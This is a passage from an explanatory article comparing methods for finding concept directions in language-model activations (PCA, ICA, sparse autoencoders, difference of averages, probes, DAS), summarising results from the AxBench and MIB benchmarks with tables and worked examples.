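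Liu and Han propose independent component analysis (ICA), an alternative that needs much less computation. ICA begins like PCA, by centring the vectors and finding their principal components. It then rescales the components to equal variance, a step known as whitening, which leaves the variance the same in every direction. Finally, it searches for the rotation that makes the scores along each axis as different as possible from a bell curve. Scores along a direction that mixes many features tend to follow a bell curve, because sums of many independent quantities do, whereas a direction for one rare feature has scores near zero for most tokens and large scores for a few.

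ICA can succeed where PCA mixes features. In the first section's example, with words at (3, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−3, −1), the directions for part of speech and number were 45 degrees apart, and neither principal component matched either of them. Whitening makes the two directions perpendicular. The scores along each take only two values, which is far from a bell curve, so ICA would find both. But ICA returns at most *d* directions, so it can't find all the features of a model with superposition.

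The method often fails on real transformers because some vectors are unusually long and a few components never settle. Liu and Han first scale every vector to length 1. With a million vectors per layer from GPT-2 Small, this increased the number of layers where the method converged from 2 to 8 out of 12. Also accepting layers where at least 95% of the components had settled increased it to 10.

They then compared methods on GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B. In a test of how well a few features predict a label, ICA was competitive with public SAEs and consistently better than PCA. When they changed a small or medium number of components to disrupt one concept and leave others alone, ICA did better than the SAEs. They conclude that how far the activations along a direction depart from a bell curve is a better indicator of whether people can interpret the direction than the variance of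 those activations.

### AxBench: one component against labelled examples

PCA, SAEs and ICA all work without labels. When the concept is already known, the simplest method is to collect examples with and without it and subtract one group's average activation from the other's, which is how Lu and colleagues found their axis. Another method is to train a linear probe to tell the two groups apart.

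*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on 500 concepts in each of two layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The concepts came from descriptions of Gemma Scope features. For each concept, a language model wrote 72 responses that express it, and the Gemma model wrote 72 ordinary ones for contrast.

For detection, Wu and colleagues used each method to score new texts. The table below gives the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For steering, they added a multiple of the method's direction to the model's activations while it answered everyday instructions. Another model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is 0 if any rating is 0. Wu and colleagues tried 14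 strengths for each concept, chose the best on half of the instructions and reported the score on the other half.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 (trained to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
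| PCA on differences between random pairs | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

PCA came tenth of twelve methods at both detection and steering. The linear probe was almost the best detector but steered slightly worse than PCA, so detection performance is a poor guide to steering performance. "Prompting" here means asking a model whether the concept is present (detection) or telling it to include the concept (steering).

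PCA did poorly largely because of how Wu and colleagues used it. They took the texts that express the concept, subtracted their average and kept the first component. Subtracting the average removes whatever these texts have in common, including much of the concept. Suppose that two texts with the concept are at (5, 3) and (5, −3), and two without it are at (0, 3) and (0, −3). The difference of averages is (5, 0), which separates the two pairs perfectly. PCA on the first pair finds only the direction (0, 1), which has nothing to do with the concept. PCA on all four texts finds the same direction first, because the variance is 9 along the second axis and 6.25 along the first. Wu and colleagues likewise found no significant difference when they ran PCA on both sets of texts.

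Massive activations dominated the first component of Gemma-2-2B in Delisle and Tan's tests, and may have made this worse. The version of PCA that did slightly better in AxBench scales each difference to length 1, which limits the influence of very long vectors.

AxBench shows that the first principal component is a poor estimate of a given concept's direction. It tested only that component, so the others could still contain the concept.

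The choice of feature matters for SAEs too. Jørgensen and Hansen matched Gemma Scope features to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept the 50 best matches per forum. On several forums, these features steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA, a light form of retraining that scored around 0.6 in AxBench. Prompting remained better. The comparison somewhat favours SAEs, since the procedure chose the concepts together with the features, and prompting also scored higher on these simpler concepts. But steering with these features also brought the intended topic into the answers nearly as reliably as prompting did, so poor labels had probably lowered SAEs' scores considerably in the original benchmark.

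### MIB: choosing among all the components

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, gave PCA a better chance. Their benchmark tests whether a method can find the part of an activation vector that holds one step of a calculation. One example is the carried 1 in 17 + 25. The model also processes 30 + 47, where nothing is carried. The experimenters copy the relevant part of the second activation vector into the first. For a single direction v, this gives

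h₁ + ((h₂ − h₁) · v) v

This is steering with the strength set by a real input. If v holds only the carried digit, the model should now answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

Mueller and colleagues used training examples to learn which principal components to swap, rather than relying on the first. They chose SAE features and the vector's original coordinates in the same way. They also tested distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses the examples to learn the directions themselves. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers.

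| What the swap should change | DAS | Original coordinates | Principal components | SAE features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions: position of the answer | 74 | 69 | 72 | 55 | 47 |
| Science questions: answer letter | 88 | 85 | 84 | 74 | 68 |
| Colour questions: position of the answer | 77 | 66 | 53 | 58 | 46 |
| Colour questions: answer letter | 94 | 86 | 65 | 80 | 77 |
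| Addition: carried digit | 54 | 47 | 37 | 38 | 35 |
| Facts about cities: country | 58 | 53 | 48 | 50 | 47 |

PCA beat SAE features on the science questions by 10 points for the answer letter and 17 for its position. In Gemma-2 2B, the gaps were 8 and 10. At its best layer in Llama, PCA scored 83 for the position, close to DAS (84) and well above SAEs (67).

SAEs did better than principal components on most of the colour questions and scored one to three points higher on every measure for facts about cities. Mueller and colleagues describe SAE features as the weakest option apart from swapping the whole vector, but that is clearly true only for the science questions. Neither method found the carried digit reliably, and the model may not compute one.

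PCA did much worse on the colour questions than on the other multiple-choice questions, although both kinds have four options and the colour questions are easier ("A box is brown. What color is a box?"). Mueller and colleagues suspect that about 100 examples were too few. A hundred vectors have at most 99 principal components, while the layer has 4,096 dimensions, so PCA cannot capture anything that distinguishes new questions outside those 99 directions. This would also explain how PCA could do worse than swapping the whole vector, which leaves nothing out. The SAEs had already learned their features from billions of tokens and needed the examples only to choose among those features.

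The science set has thousands of questions, enough for PCA to find components suited to the task. PCA does best when the experimenter has held most other things constant. When every prompt is a multiple-choice question, the answer and its position are among the main things that vary at the last token. In AxBench, by contrast, a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge was only one of many differences between texts.

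The original coordinates did as well as the principal components or better in nearly every test. DAS usually did better than both, so good directions exist that are not aligned with the original axes, but variance is not a reliable way to find them. Linear methods may not be enough for some variables. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a later competition based on the same benchmark, reports substantial improvements from methods that use non-linear functions.

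### PCA as a first look

When a researcher has labelled examples of a concept, subtracting two averages is a better choice than PCA because it takes even less computation and did much better in AxBench. PCA is more useful earlier, when nobody knows which concept to label.

PCA takes little enough compute to run on every layer and repeat on different texts. It has few settings to tune, and the same vectors always give the same components, apart from their signs, as long as no two eigenvalues are equal. An SAE's most important features can change from one training run to the next. ICA may give directions that are easier to interpret, but its search does not always converge.

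The Assistant Axis is a good example of using PCA to find a distinction without starting from labels, in this case how assistant-like each role was. Lu and colleagues noticed the distinction in the first component, then measured it directly by subtracting averages. They recommend the subtraction for other models, because the first component may not be the same.
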